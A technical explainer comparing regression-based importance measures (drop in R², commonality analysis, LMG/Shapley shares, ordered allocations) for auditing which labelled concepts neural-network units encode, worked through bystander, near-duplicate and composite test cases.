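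Grömping ran into a related difficulty when she compared importance measures on fertility data from 182 Swiss provinces. An earlier analysis had included squared terms for two of the variables, so each took up two columns. She left the squared terms out because some of the simpler measures, including squared standardised coefficients, do not easily combine several columns into one score. This lowered the model's R² by more than ten percentage points.

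The squared coefficient of a single-column concept is the variance of its term in the regression. An auditor can score a categorical concept in the same way, by adding up the terms for all its columns in each example and taking the variance of the total. This avoids the problem because changing the reference category only adds a constant to the total, which doesn't affect the variance. The score for imaging site is therefore 0.13 in every coding.

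### The dispute over what a coefficient measures

Even a perfectly estimated coefficient may not measure importance. Grömping describes a decades-old disagreement about this. In a 1982 book on regression, Achen distinguished a variable's theoretical importance from its importance for the spread of the outcome. He preferred the raw coefficient for theoretical importance, provided the variable has a natural scale. He accepted the standardised coefficient as the measure of importance for spread, but thought researchers seldom had good reason to measure that. Darlington defended the standardised coefficient with an argument similar to Achen's for the raw one.

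Achen's distinction matters for concepts that are either present or absent. In the earlier ruler example, the raw coefficient is 2 however common rulers are, while the squared standardised coefficient depends heavily on how many photographs contain one. An auditor who wants to know how the unit responds to a ruler should prefer the raw coefficient. The raw coefficient is less useful for comparing a ruler with a patient's age, which has no equally natural step, or for averaging over units with different scales.

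Bring objected to standardised coefficients for correlated variables on geometric grounds, and Grömping agrees. In her view, scaling by the variable's own spread is artificial and fits neither theoretical importance nor influence on the variability of the outcome. The scaling is awkward in the near-duplicate case, where A's coefficient of 0.5 describes what happens when A rises by one standard deviation and B stays fixed. Among examples with the same value of B, the standard deviation of A is only 0.31, so this would be a change of more than three of these smaller standard deviations. If A and B are a blue forehead and a blue crown, the coefficient describes birds that hardly appear in the dataset.

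This objection is somewhat weaker for neural networks than for the social data that statisticians mostly had in mind, because a researcher can sometimes produce the missing examples. Rane and colleagues inserted artificial microscope lenses and timestamps into skin photographs, and someone could repaint a bird's forehead and see how the unit responds. A coefficient is then a prediction that an experiment can check, though the prediction may fail if the unit is not linear that far from the data. Bring's objection applies in full to the brain scans, because nobody knows how to change a participant's income in the image while leaving everything else alone.

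An auditor who accepts the objection can multiply the coefficient by the standard deviation the concept still has with the others fixed, √(1 − Rⱼ²). Squaring the result gives βⱼ²(1 − Rⱼ²), which equals the drop in R² from removing the concept from the full model.

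## The drop in R-squared when a concept is removed

An auditor can also compute this score without looking at any coefficients, by fitting the full model, refitting it without one concept, and subtracting:

drop of concept k = R²(all) − R²(all but k)

If a concept has several columns, as imaging site does, the auditor removes all of them together. The choice of reference category then doesn't affect the drop in R-squared, because the regression makes the same predictions under every coding.

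Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend this kind of score for deciding whether another measurement is worth collecting. An auditor who already has labels for age and sex could use it to judge how much an income label would add to the explanation of a layer. The score is less useful for testing whether the layer encodes income, because income may add little to the explanation once the other labels are included, even if the layer encodes it strongly.

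### Names for the drop, and the textbook partial R²

Grömping lists the drop in R-squared as the squared semipartial (or part) correlation and reports that Darlington called it "usefulness". *Semipartial* means that the auditor adjusts the concept for the other concepts but does not adjust the unit. *Covariance-Insured Screening* (2018) defines the semipartial correlation as the correlation between the outcome and the residuals from regressing one predictor on all the others.

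In analysis of variance, the drop is a variable's Type III sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. The built-in function anova in the programming language R instead computes shares that depend on the order in which the variables enter the model. Grömping usually prefers the function Anova from the package car, which computes shares similar in concept to the drop. Machine-learning researchers call the refitting procedure "leave-one-covariate-out", or LOCO. *A principled framework for comparing Variable Importance* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) describes LOCO as one of several ways to estimate the total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis.

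Two of the names are confusing. Harp (1967), in *Use of Marginal R2 and Partial r2 in a Multiple Regression Analysis*, called the drop "marginal R²", which is what Rane and colleagues call the R² of a concept on its own. Rane and colleagues in turn call the drop "partial R²", which in statistics textbooks is a different quantity:

textbook partial R² = (R²(all) − R²(all but k)) / (1 − R²(all but k))

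Partial R² divides the drop in R² by the variance that the other concepts leave unexplained, while semipartial R² is the drop itself. Authors still confuse the two. In an analysis of the energy that AI software agents use, *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) reports a "semipartial R²" but gives the textbook formula for partial R².

The denominator can make a large difference. In the near-duplicate case, A's drop is 0.024 but its textbook partial R² is 0.49, because B alone leaves only 0.049 of the variance unexplained and A accounts for about half of that. Within one unit, the two measures rank the concepts in the same order, but over a layer they can disagree. Suppose A raises R² from 0.96 to 0.98 in one unit and adds nothing in another, while B adds nothing in the first unit and raises R² from 0 to 0.20 in the second. B has the larger average drop (0.10 against 0.01), but A has the larger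 average partial R² (0.25 against 0.10). Harp pointed out that the drops are directly comparable because they are all shares of the same total variance, which is a good reason to prefer them for a layer too.

### Why the drop is a rescaled coefficient

To see where βₖ²(1 − Rₖ²) comes from, split concept k into the part that the other concepts predict, ĉₖ, and the residual c̃ₖ, which has a variance of 1 − Rₖ². The full model's prediction for a unit is then

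βₖc̃ₖ + (βₖĉₖ + the terms for the other concepts)

Everything in the bracket is a combination of the other concepts. What the bracket leaves out, βₖc̃ₖ and the noise, is uncorrelated with all of them, so the bracket is exactly what the regression predicts after the auditor removes concept k. The two parts of the prediction are also uncorrelated with each other, which means that their variances add up. Removing the concept therefore loses the variance of βₖc̃ₖ:

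drop = βₖ²(1 − Rₖ²)

The drop is the squared coefficient multiplied by 1 − Rₖ², the share of the concept's variance that the other concepts can't predict. This is the same as dividing the squared coefficient by the variance inflation factor. The factor depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every unit. An auditor can therefore get a layer's drop for a single-column concept by multiplying the concept's average squared coefficient by 1 − Rₖ².

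The drop is also closely related to the t-statistic, which is a coefficient divided by its standard error. If the full model has q columns and the auditor has n examples, then for a single-column concept

t² = drop × (n − q − 1) / (1 − R²)

All the terms except the drop are the same for every concept in a given unit, so ranking the concepts by drop or by the size of their t-statistics gives the same order. Harp gave an equivalent formula using F, which for one column is the square of t. With either formula, the auditor can compute all the drops from one fit instead of refitting the model 30 times. The two rankings can differ across a whole layer, though. In a unit where R² is high, a small drop can produce a large t, so averaging t² over the units would give more weight to the units that the concepts explain well.

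### Scores on the test cases

| Case | Drop for each concept | Sum | R² of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | A 0.41, B 0 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Near-duplicate | A 0.024, B 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.975 |
| Opposing | A 0.41, B 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Composite bystander | A 0.11, B 0.11, Z 0 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Both bystanders score zero because removing a concept with a zero coefficient never lowers R². Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that an importance measure should at least satisfy their "minimal axiom", which requires a variable's importance to be zero exactly when the variable is independent of the outcome given all the other variables. For linear relationships, the drop in R² satisfies this axiom, but marginal R² does not.

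Bystanders still affect the scores of the other concepts. In the bystander case, A explains 64 per cent of the unit's variance on its own but scores only 0.41, because B can still predict 23 per cent after the auditor removes A. In the composite case, A and B would each score 0.25 if nobody had labelled Z. Adding Z cuts both scores by more than half, although the unit doesn't depend on Z and Z itself scores zero.

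The drops can also add up to more than R², as in the opposing case. B predicts nothing on its own there, so removing A lowers R² by the full 0.41. Removing B instead lowers it by 0.15, because A predicts the unit less well without B to correct for the overlap.

### Near-copies make each other look dispensable

The drop is most misleading in the near-duplicate case. A and B together explain 97.5 per cent of the unit's variance, yet each has a drop of only 0.024, because the regression can use either in place of the other. A third concept that accounted for the remaining 2.5 per cent would rank above both. An auditor who discarded every concept with a drop below 0.025 would lose both A and B, and with them nearly all the variance the regression could explain. Removing one concept at a time and recomputing the scores is safer, because A's drop rises from 0.024 to 0.95 once B is out of the model.

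A driver's score therefore depends on which other concepts the auditor has labelled. If a unit depends only on A, with a coefficient of 0.8, A scores 0.64 when it is the only labelled concept. Adding a label that correlates with A at 0.95 lowers this score to 0.06, and adding one that correlates at 0.99 lowers it to 0.01. For example, a team that labels both the forehead and the crown of every bird could conclude that a layer hardly encodes either, while a team that labels only the crown finds that it is the most important concept. Rane and colleagues warn that the drop may shrink to near zero even for important concepts. A larger auditing dataset doesn't help, because the 0.024 contains no sampling error.

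Moderate correlations shrink the drop much less. If a regression has just two concepts, correlated at 0.5 as scan date and table position roughly are, each concept's drop is only a quarter smaller than its squared coefficient.

*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) calls this effect "correlation bias" and lists measures that avoid it. One is the average squared slope of the outcome with respect to the variable, which in a linear regression is the squared raw coefficient. Another is the variance of the variable's own term in the model, which in a linear regression is the squared standardised coefficient if the unit has variance 1. Avoiding the bias this way therefore means using the coefficients, which have large sampling errors when concepts correlate. Choosing between drops and coefficients also doesn't help an auditor decide between two near-copies. If they are the only concepts, each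 one's drop is its squared standardised coefficient reduced by the same factor, so both measures give the same unreliable ranking.

### Removing concepts as a group

An auditor can remove near-copies together instead of trying to separate them. The drop for a group is R²(all) minus the R² of the model without any of the group's members. For the pair in the near-duplicate case, this drop is 0.975. Rane and colleagues sort their UK Biobank variables into six categories, such as cognitive tests and scanner settings. The scanner settings correlate strongly with each other, so it would make sense to remove that whole category and report one score for it. The auditor would learn how much the layer depends on how the scan was made, but not which setting it depends on.

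Groups need to be chosen with some care, because a group's drop still excludes whatever it shares with concepts outside the group. In the composite case, the unit depends only on A and B, but removing both lowers R² from 0.50 to just 0.36 because Z can still predict the remaining 0.36. An auditor who grouped blur and glare but left the label for poor image quality out of the group would give the group a score of 0.14, compared with 0.50 if it included all three labels. It's probably best to group the labels by their correlations before looking at any importance scores, since otherwise it is easy to pick the grouping that gives the expected answer.

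### Commonality analysis

Commonality analysis reports the shared variance explicitly. It divides R² into one part unique to each concept, which is the concept's drop, and one part for every combination of concepts. With two concepts there is only one shared part:

shared part = R² − drop of c₁ − drop of c₂

It is 0.23 in the bystander case and 0.93 in the near-duplicate case, where the high value shows that the two tiny drops are misleading. In the opposing case it is −0.15. A negative share means that the concepts together explain more variance than the sum of what each explains alone, as happens with a suppressor.

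With three concepts there are four shared parts. In the composite case, A and Z share 0.14, B and Z share 0.14, all three share 0.08, and the part shared by A and B but not Z is −0.08. Together with the drops, these add up to 0.50. The shared parts show that Z predicts the unit only through what it has in common with A and B, which an auditor could not tell from Z's drop of zero.

However, q concepts produce 2^q − 1 parts, which is 1,023 for ten concepts and over a billion for thirty. Grömping sees limited use in this much detail and would rather put the effort into a better model than into a finer breakdown of an inherently crude analysis. Applying the method to groups of concepts is more manageable, since six categories produce only 63 parts.

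Harp used a much simpler version in a study of the sales of 110 convenience foods. He listed the drop for each variable and gave a single figure for the "joint effects", defined as R² minus the sum of the drops. This takes almost no extra work, and an auditor could tell from a large figure that the drops leave out a large shared part. A small figure doesn't rule out large shared parts, because positive and negative ones can cancel, both within a unit and between units. In the earlier layer with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 on one unit and 0.5 and −0.5 on the other, a correlation of 0.6 gives shared parts of 0.48 and −0.12, which average to 0.18 for the layer.

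### The score of a useless concept

In a finite auditing dataset, removing a useless concept almost always lowers R² slightly, because the regression will have used it to fit some of the noise. The size of this effect follows from the formula for the drop. The expected squared coefficient of a useless concept is its sampling variance, which is about (1 − R²) / (n(1 − Rₖ²)). Multiplying by 1 − Rₖ² cancels the correlation with the other concepts. A more exact calculation replaces n by n − 1:

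expected drop of a useless concept ≈ (1 − R²) / (n − 1)

This floor is the same for every irrelevant single-column concept, however strongly it correlates with the others, which gives the drop a clear advantage over squared coefficients. In the earlier case with 500 examples and an R² of 0.2, the irrelevant concept with a correlation of 0.95 had an expected squared coefficient of about 0.016, but its expected drop is only 0.0016.

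The floor still matters when there are many concepts. Under the same conditions, the drops for twenty useless concepts add up to about 3 percentage points of variance, compared with the 20 points that the real concepts explain. If the real concepts are correlated, their drops may add up to less than 3 points. Suppose the 20 points come from two concepts with equal coefficients and a correlation of 0.95. Each then has a true drop of 0.5 points. If the auditor rescales the scores to sum to 1, the twenty useless concepts will get about 71 per cent of the total.

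The floor also rises in proportion to the number of columns a concept adds. Employment status has three categories in the UK Biobank data and so adds two columns. Even if it were useless, it would score about twice as high as a useless yes-or-no label. Without a correction, concepts with many categories tend to look more important than they are.

### Lowering the floor

*Adjusted R²* corrects for the number of columns:

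adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − q − 1)

For a single-column concept, the drop in adjusted R² equals the ordinary drop minus an estimate of the floor, all multiplied by (n − 1)/(n − q). A useless concept therefore scores zero on average. The subtraction is equivalent to subtracting the squared standard error from the squared coefficient before rescaling it. In any one unit, a useless concept scores below zero about two times in three. Replacing these negative values with zero before averaging over the units would restore roughly half of the floor, so the auditor should leave them in.

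The adjustment assumes that the examples are independent and that the noise is equally large for all of them. ReLU units may violate the second assumption, because many of them output exactly zero on a large share of the examples. If the dataset contains several scans of the same person, the examples are not independent, and the adjustment will usually be too small.

*Cross-validated R²* needs fewer assumptions. The auditor splits the examples into parts, fits the regression on all but one part, scores it on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has been used for scoring. Keeping all scans of one person in the same part also deals with the dependence between them. But cross-validation overcorrects. A useless concept makes predictions on new examples slightly worse, so its score, the drop in R² when it is removed, is negative on average. Weak concepts can also score below zero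 if their true drop is smaller than the error added by estimating their coefficient. Rare concepts are also a problem. If the auditor split 500 ISIC photographs into five parts, a typical part would contain only one photograph with a ruler.

More labelled examples reduce the floor itself. For an R² of 0.2, the expected scores of useless concepts are roughly as follows:

| Score | Examples | One useless concept | Twenty useless concepts |
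|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drop | 500 | 0.0016 | 0.03 |
| Drop in adjusted R² | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in five-fold cross-validated R² | 500 | −0.002 | −0.04 |
| Ordinary drop | 5,000 | 0.00016 | 0.003 |

Adjusted R² seems the best default for a linear regression because it takes almost no extra computation and, at 500 examples, is less biased than cross-validated R². Cross-validation is better if the examples are clearly dependent. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that, for general machine-learning models, methods based on refitting had poorer statistical properties than other estimators of the same quantity. This is probably because the two models are fitted separately and each adds error to the difference.

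Adjusted R² can't make an imprecise score precise, however. In a worked example on student ratings of instructors, a teaching page from the University of Vermont (2001) gives a confidence interval of nearly 12 to nearly 38 per cent of the variance for the drop due to teaching skills. Subtracting the floor would shift such an interval slightly but leave it about as wide. Only more examples would narrow it. In simulations by Rane and colleagues, the ordinary drop needed about 5,000 examples to match ICON's accuracy in the last hidden layer.

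## Shapley and LMG shares: averaging over every order of entry

Marginal R² is a concept's gain in R² when it enters the regression first, and the drop is its gain when it enters last. In the near-duplicate case, A gains 0.95 by entering first and 0.024 by entering last, and the data give no reason to prefer either position. The LMG share is the average gain over every order in which the concepts could enter. For one unit, an auditor computes it in three steps:

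1. Put the concepts in some order.
2. Enter them into the regression one at a time, and record how much each one raises R².
3. Do the same for every other order, and average each concept's gains.

In the earlier example with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5, c₁ adds 0.64 when it enters first, and c₂ then adds 0.12. In the opposite order, c₂ adds 0.49 and c₁ then adds 0.27. The averages are 0.455 for c₁ and 0.305 for c₂.

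The gains from a single order are the sequential (Type I) shares that the R function anova reports. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (Redell, 2019) describes this division as "first come first serve", since the variance two concepts share goes to whichever enters first. Averaging over all orders removes this dependence. The gains add up to the full model's R² in every order, so their averages do too.

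### The formula and Shapley's axioms

A concept's gain depends only on which concepts entered before it and not on the sequence in which they did so. Many orders therefore give the same gain, and the average over orders becomes a weighted average over sets:

share of concept k = Σ w(S) × (R²(S and k) − R²(S))

w(S) = s! (q − s − 1)! / q!

The sum runs over every set S of concepts other than k, including the empty set. The number of concepts in S is s, and the total number of concepts is q. The weight is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before k.

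Grömping gives an equivalent calculation. For each set size from 0 to q − 1, it finds the average gain from adding the concept to sets of that size, then averages those q numbers. The first number is the marginal R² and the last is the drop, so each has a weight of 1/q. With the 31 variables of the binge-drinking audit, a bystander with a marginal R² of 0.23 would score at least 0.007 (0.23 divided by 31), whatever the other 30 variables were.

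The same formula has a second origin in game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a group should divide what they earn together, when each member's contribution depends on who else has joined. In a regression, the concepts are the members and R² is what they earn. Shapley proved that only one rule has all of the following properties:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two concepts that add the same amount to every set of the others get equal shares.
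- A concept that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- If two totals are added together, each concept's share of the sum is the sum of its two shares.

The third property is weaker than exclusion. In the bystander case, B adds nothing once A is in the model, but it adds 0.23 when it enters alone, so Shapley's rule doesn't require B's share to be zero.

A layer's R² is the average over its units, so by the last property, a concept's share for the layer is the average of its shares for the units. Rane and colleagues apply the method to the layer's average R², which gives the same result as scoring each unit and averaging afterwards. In the earlier example, the two concepts have coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 on one unit and 0.5 and −0.5 on the other. If their correlation is 0.6, each concept's share is 0.40 on the first unit and 0.10 on the second. Each concept's share for the layer is then 0.25,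 and the two shares add up to the layer's R² of 0.50.

This no longer works if the auditor first converts each unit's shares to percentages. Suppose A explains half of one unit's variance, B explains a twentieth of another's, and neither explains anything else. A accounts for 91 per cent of the layer's explained variance, but averaging the two units' percentages would give each concept 50 per cent.

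### Which R² to divide

*Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) gives two conditions that make a fit measure's Shapley shares easy to interpret. The measure should be zero for a model without predictors, and it should never fall when a predictor enters. Ordinary R² meets both conditions, so LMG shares are never negative. Adjusted R² and cross-validated R² can fall when a useless concept enters, so shares computed from them can be negative.

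They also recommend a measure with a maximum of 1, because each share is then a fraction of the best possible fit. Dividing the shares by the model's own R² shows only how the concepts compare with each other. In a hidden layer of the skin-cancer network, the concepts left at least 80 per cent of the variance unexplained, so a concept with a quarter of the explained variance would account for at most 5 per cent of the layer's variance. Reporting only the quarter would make the concept look far more important than it is.

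### Rediscoveries

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed the averaging method in a 1980 textbook. According to Grömping, their justification was rather ad hoc and the method required too much computation for the time. William Kruskal made the idea better known in 1987, though he mainly suggested a variant whose scores don't sum to R². Chevan and Sutherland extended the method to other kinds of regression in 1991 under the name "hierarchical partitioning", and a year later Stufken pointed out that their method was the Shapley value.

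Budescu rediscovered the LMG shares again in 1993, as part of his "dominance analysis". Lipovetsky and Conklin derived the same shares from game theory in 2001. Grömping thinks many fields reinvented existing methods because none was accepted as standard.

Engineers who study computer simulations use a more general version called "Shapley effects", which Owen proposed in 2014 (described in Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021, *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*). Shapley effects replace the R² of a linear regression with the share of variance that the inputs explain, linearly or not. For a layer, this would also count concepts that the units encode nonlinearly. But the auditor would have to estimate the average activation for many combinations of concepts, which is hard with 30 concepts and a few thousand examples.

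Machine-learning researchers mostly know Shapley values from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017 to divide a single prediction among a model's inputs. LMG divides the variance explained over a whole dataset, and the two can give different results for bystanders. Redell builds shares of R² from SHAP values by subtracting a variable's contribution from every prediction, measuring how much the error grows, and rescaling the results to add up to R². In a linear regression, the common version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent gives no contribution to a variable with a zero coefficient. Redell's method would therefore give A the full 0.64 and B nothing in the bystander case, whereas LMG gives B a positive share. Because "Shapley R²" can refer to either method, an auditor who sees the term should check which one is meant.

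### Two concepts

With two concepts there are only two orders, so the LMG share is the average of marginal R² and the drop:

share of c₁ = ½[β₁² + 2β₁β₂ρ + β₂²ρ²] + ½[β₁² − β₁²ρ²]

= β₁² + β₁β₂ρ + ½(β₂² − β₁²)ρ²

The first term is the concept's own squared coefficient, and the second is half of the cross term. The third term moves credit from the concept with the larger squared coefficient to the other. In the example with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, it moves 0.025 from c₁ to c₂.

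This transfer happens because correlated concepts partly predict each other. When c₁ enters first, it also gains β₂²ρ² of the variance that comes from c₂. When it enters last, it loses β₁²ρ² of its own variance to c₂. If c₁ has the larger coefficient, it loses more than it gains.

The transfer grows with the square of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95 in the bystander case, A's share would be 0.35 and B's 0.29, although the unit still depends only on A. Grömping also found that the shares of four variables with coefficients of 4, 1, 1 and 0.3 became much more equal as the correlations rose. She considers this reasonable, because when variables correlate perfectly there is no information about any difference between them.

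| Case | Concept | Gain when first | Gain when last | LMG share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | A | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Bystander | B | 0.23 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Near-duplicate | A and B, each | 0.95 | 0.024 | 0.49 |
| Opposing | A | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Opposing | B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

LMG handles the near-duplicates well, giving them equal shares that add up to 0.975. In the opposing case, it also detects B, which marginal R² misses completely. A concept with a nonzero coefficient always gets a positive LMG share, because it raises R² at least when it enters last. The bystander also gets a positive share (0.12).

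Il Idrissi and colleagues show that, with two inputs, LMG gives each one its unique part plus half of the shared part. In the bystander case, commonality analysis gave a shared part of 0.23, so A gets 0.41 + 0.115 = 0.525 and B gets 0.115. With any number of concepts, LMG splits each shared part equally among the concepts that share it, including any whose coefficient is zero.

With only two concepts, all four measures rank them in the same order. The drop for c₁ is R² minus the marginal R² of c₂, and the drop for c₂ is R² minus the marginal R² of c₁, so the two drops differ by the same amount as the two marginal scores. Each LMG share is the average of a concept's drop and its marginal R², so the shares also differ by that amount. Squared coefficients are the drops divided by 1 − ρ², which preserves the order. The rankings still match after averaging over a layer, so the measures can rank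 two concepts differently only when the regression includes at least three.

LMG shares are also much more stable than squared coefficients when concepts correlate strongly. In the earlier example with two coefficients of 0.2, a correlation of 0.95 and 500 examples, the true squared coefficients are both 0.04, but their estimates typically differ by about 0.1. The true LMG shares are both 0.078, and their estimates typically differ by about 0.01. The ranking is equally unreliable under either measure, because both measures always rank the two concepts the same way. But an auditor who sees two nearly equal shares is less likely to trust the ranking.

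Auditors often compute bootstrap confidence intervals for the shares by resampling the examples and recomputing the shares many times. Grömping reports that these intervals were somewhat too narrow in some of her simulations, with error rates up to about twice the nominal level. At the highest rate, a nominal 95 per cent interval would miss the true share about one time in ten.

### The composite bystander ranks first

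In the composite case, where Z correlates with both A and B but has no effect of its own, the calculation needs the R² for every set of concepts. A alone and B alone each explain 0.25, and Z alone explains 0.36. A and B together explain 0.50, and Z with either one of them explains 0.3906. All three explain 0.50, because Z adds nothing to A and B. The six orders then give these gains:

| Order of entry | A | B | Z |
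|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, Z | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| A, Z, B | 0.2500 | 0.1094 | 0.1406 |
| B, A, Z | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| B, Z, A | 0.1094 | 0.2500 | 0.1406 |
| Z, A, B | 0.0306 | 0.1094 | 0.3600 |
| Z, B, A | 0.1094 | 0.0306 | 0.3600 |
| Average (LMG share) | 0.1666 | 0.1666 | 0.1669 |

Z ranks first, although the unit doesn't depend on it. Its lead of 0.0003 is far too small to matter in a real audit, but it still gets a third of the explained variance. If Z correlated with A and B at 0.65 instead of 0.6, its share would be 0.20, compared with 0.15 each for A and B.

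A bystander needs fairly strong correlations to do this, stronger than under marginal R². In the earlier example with four uncorrelated drivers, a fifth concept that correlated with each of them at 0.25 matched them on marginal R², but its LMG share is only 0.06, compared with 0.14 for each driver. With correlations of 0.4, its share is 0.18 and each driver's is 0.12. Broad labels such as image quality are therefore still a problem for LMG, though a smaller one than for marginal R².

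### Copies divide a concept's share

Suppose a unit depends on two uncorrelated concepts, a blue crown with a coefficient of 0.6 and a hooked bill with a coefficient of 0.5. Their LMG shares are 0.36 and 0.25. If the auditor adds a label for a blue forehead that is an exact copy of the crown label, the crown and forehead get 0.18 each, and the bill has the largest share. A forehead label that correlates with the crown at 0.95 has nearly the same effect. Even if its coefficient is zero, it gets a share of 0.16, and the crown's share falls to 0.20.

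Removing concepts based on their drop would be much worse here, because a perfect copy reduces the crown's drop to zero. LMG only divides the credit between the two copies, whose shares still total 0.36. But an auditor reading the ranking from the top would conclude that the bill matters most.

When the concepts correlate, copying one of them also changes the shares of the others. In the bystander case, B has a share of 0.12. If the auditor enters B twice, the two copies together get 0.15, and A falls from 0.52 to 0.49. Nine copies get 0.21 in total, and A gets 0.43. More copies make it more likely that one of them enters before A and is credited with the variance they share with A. A team that records one property in many slightly different ways will therefore overstate that property's importance.

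The remedy is to enter near-copies as a block, so that the group counts as one concept in every order. The crown and forehead together would then get 0.36 and rank above the bill. The columns of a categorical concept such as imaging site should also enter as a block. For the UK Biobank variables, an auditor could use the six categories as blocks, which leaves only 720 orders.

### Should a zero coefficient mean zero importance?

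In a 2005 manuscript that Grömping discusses, Feldman set four conditions for a measure of importance. The shares must add up to R², none may be negative, a variable with a nonzero coefficient must get a nonzero share, and a variable with a zero coefficient must get a share of zero (exclusion). LMG meets all of these except exclusion. Feldman regarded variables with zero coefficients as "spurious", and he designed an alternative measure that gives them zero shares by weighting the orders unequally.

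Grömping agrees that exclusion makes sense for prediction if all the variables with nonzero coefficients are available. She objects to it when the researcher is studying causes, and she explains why with two causal diagrams, each with three variables and an outcome.

In the first diagram, c₁ influences c₂ and c₃, and all three influence the outcome directly. The second diagram swaps c₁ and c₂, so that c₂ influences c₁ and c₃, and all three still influence the outcome directly. If we delete the direct arrow from c₁ to the outcome in both diagrams, the coefficient of c₁ becomes zero in both regressions, because c₁ adds no information about the outcome once c₂ and c₃ are included. A share of zero would be misleading in the first diagram, where c₁ still influences the outcome through c₂ and c₃, but correct in the second, where c₁ no longer influences the outcome.

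The two diagrams lead to the same regression model, so the regression cannot show which of them is correct. Grömping sees the levelling effect of LMG as a precaution against this uncertainty. In the bystander case, B's LMG share of 0.12 is the average of the variance B accounts for under each diagram. If B causes A and A drives the unit, B's total effect on the unit is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, which accounts for 0.23 of the variance. If A causes B, B accounts for none of it.

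This defence doesn't work for the composite case. If Z were a common cause of A and B, they would correlate at 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) unless some other influence cancelled this out. They don't correlate, so Z is much more likely to be a consequence of both, as a label for poor image quality is a consequence of blur and glare. LMG ranks Z first even though changing the label would not change the photograph.

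For a layer audit, the choice depends on what the auditor means by "encodes". Suppose a unit in the binge-drinking network responds only to brain size, and the auditor has labels for brain size, sex and income. Men have larger brains on average, so sex influences the unit through brain size. Income correlates with sex but, we assume, does not affect brain size. In the full model, sex and income both have a coefficient of zero. An auditor who wants to know which property of the scan the unit responds to should want a score of zero for both, and exclusion gives that result. An auditor who is worried that the network treats men and women differently should want a positive score for sex and zero for income. Neither exclusion nor LMG gives that result, because exclusion gives sex zero and LMG gives income a positive share.

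Exclusion is probably the better default when the aim is to find shortcuts. Rane and colleagues define a false positive as a concept that gets appreciable importance even though the layer doesn't depend on it, and most bystanders in a long list of labels will be false positives. An auditor who follows up each one with new tests or retraining will waste a lot of effort.

This preference is open to challenge. The layer in the example depends on sex in the sense that the unit would respond differently if the same person had been born with the other sex. Sex would also have a clearly nonzero coefficient if nobody had labelled brain size, even though the network would be the same. The simulation that Rane and colleagues used to compare the measures doesn't show which reading of "depends" is better, because the two readings agree when no concept affects the image through another concept, as is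 the case there.

Subject knowledge can often rule out an indirect effect. Income cannot cause a person's sex, and the position of the scanner table cannot cause their age. If a concept has a substantial LMG share and a precisely estimated coefficient close to zero, the auditor should ask whether it could plausibly influence any of the concepts with larger coefficients. If it could not, it is a bystander. If it could, the regression can't rule out an indirect effect, and the auditor needs another kind of test.

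### Computing the shares

Ten concepts can enter the regression in about 3.6 million orders. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, the formula over sets reduces this to 1,024 regressions, because each set's R² has to be computed only once. But each additional concept doubles the number of sets. The UK Biobank audits have 30 concepts and an outcome, and these 31 variables form about 2.1 billion sets.

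The width of the layer need not add to the cost. Let r be the column of correlations between the concepts and one unit, and let K be the average of rrᵀ over all the units. For any set S of concepts,

layer R²(S) = trace(P_S⁻¹ K_S)

where P_S and K_S are the parts of P (the matrix of correlations among the concepts) and K that belong to the concepts in S. With 31 single-column variables, K has 31 rows and columns whether the layer has a hundred units or a million. The auditor computes it once and never has to go back to the activations. If each set then took 10 microseconds, all 2.1 billion would take about six hours. With 40 variables, the same calculation would take about four months.

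For longer lists, the usual solution is to average the gains over a random sample of orders. The gains in each order still add up to R², so the estimated shares do too. The standard error of a share is the standard deviation of the concept's gain across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders sampled. This error is largest for near-duplicates, because their gains depend heavily on which of them comes first. In the near-duplicate case, A gains either 0.95 or 0.024, so a thousand random orders would leave a standard error of about 0.015.

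Sampling each order together with its reverse reduces the error considerably. If A comes before B in one order, it comes after B in the other, so each enters before the other equally often. With only two concepts, a single such pair gives the exact shares. In the composite case, pairing cuts the standard error of Z's share to less than a fifth of its unpaired value for the same number of orders. But sampling more orders doesn't reduce the error from having few examples, so beyond a certain point the auditor gains more from labeling more examples.

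Rane and colleagues say they estimated their Shapley scores with the method of Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, but they don't say whether they sampled orders or how many they used. They must have approximated the shares in at least their largest comparisons, because 100 concepts plus the outcome give about 2.5 × 10³⁰ sets. Some of the error they measured for Shapley scores may come from that approximation.

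## Rules that divide shared variance unequally

LMG gives every order of entry the same weight, including those in which a bystander enters before the concepts it correlates with. Clouvel and colleagues describe a wider family of rules, called *random order allocations* in game theory, that allow any non-negative weights that sum to 1. An auditor can therefore choose weights that make a bystander's share zero. The shares still add up to R², and none is negative, because R² never falls when a concept enters.

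### One fixed order

The simplest rule puts all the weight on a single order of entering the concepts. Each concept's score is its sequential (Type I) share, the rise in R² when it joins the concepts ahead of it. This takes little computation, but the scores depend heavily on the order. Grömping entered five variables from the Swiss fertility data in one order and then reversed it. The reversal cut the share of explained variance assigned to draftees' army exam marks from 72.5 to 2.6 per cent and raised the share for draftees' education from 12.4 to 73.8 per cent. She considers the rule unacceptable except in the rare cases where the variables have a natural order.

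A known causal order is arguably one of those cases. In the earlier example of a unit that responds only to brain size, entering sex first credits sex with all the variance it influences through brain size. Brain size gets the rest and income gets nothing, a result that neither exclusion nor LMG provides. The same approach works in the composite case. Blur and glare cause the label for poor image quality, so they enter before it. Blur and glare then score 0.25 each, and the label scores zero.

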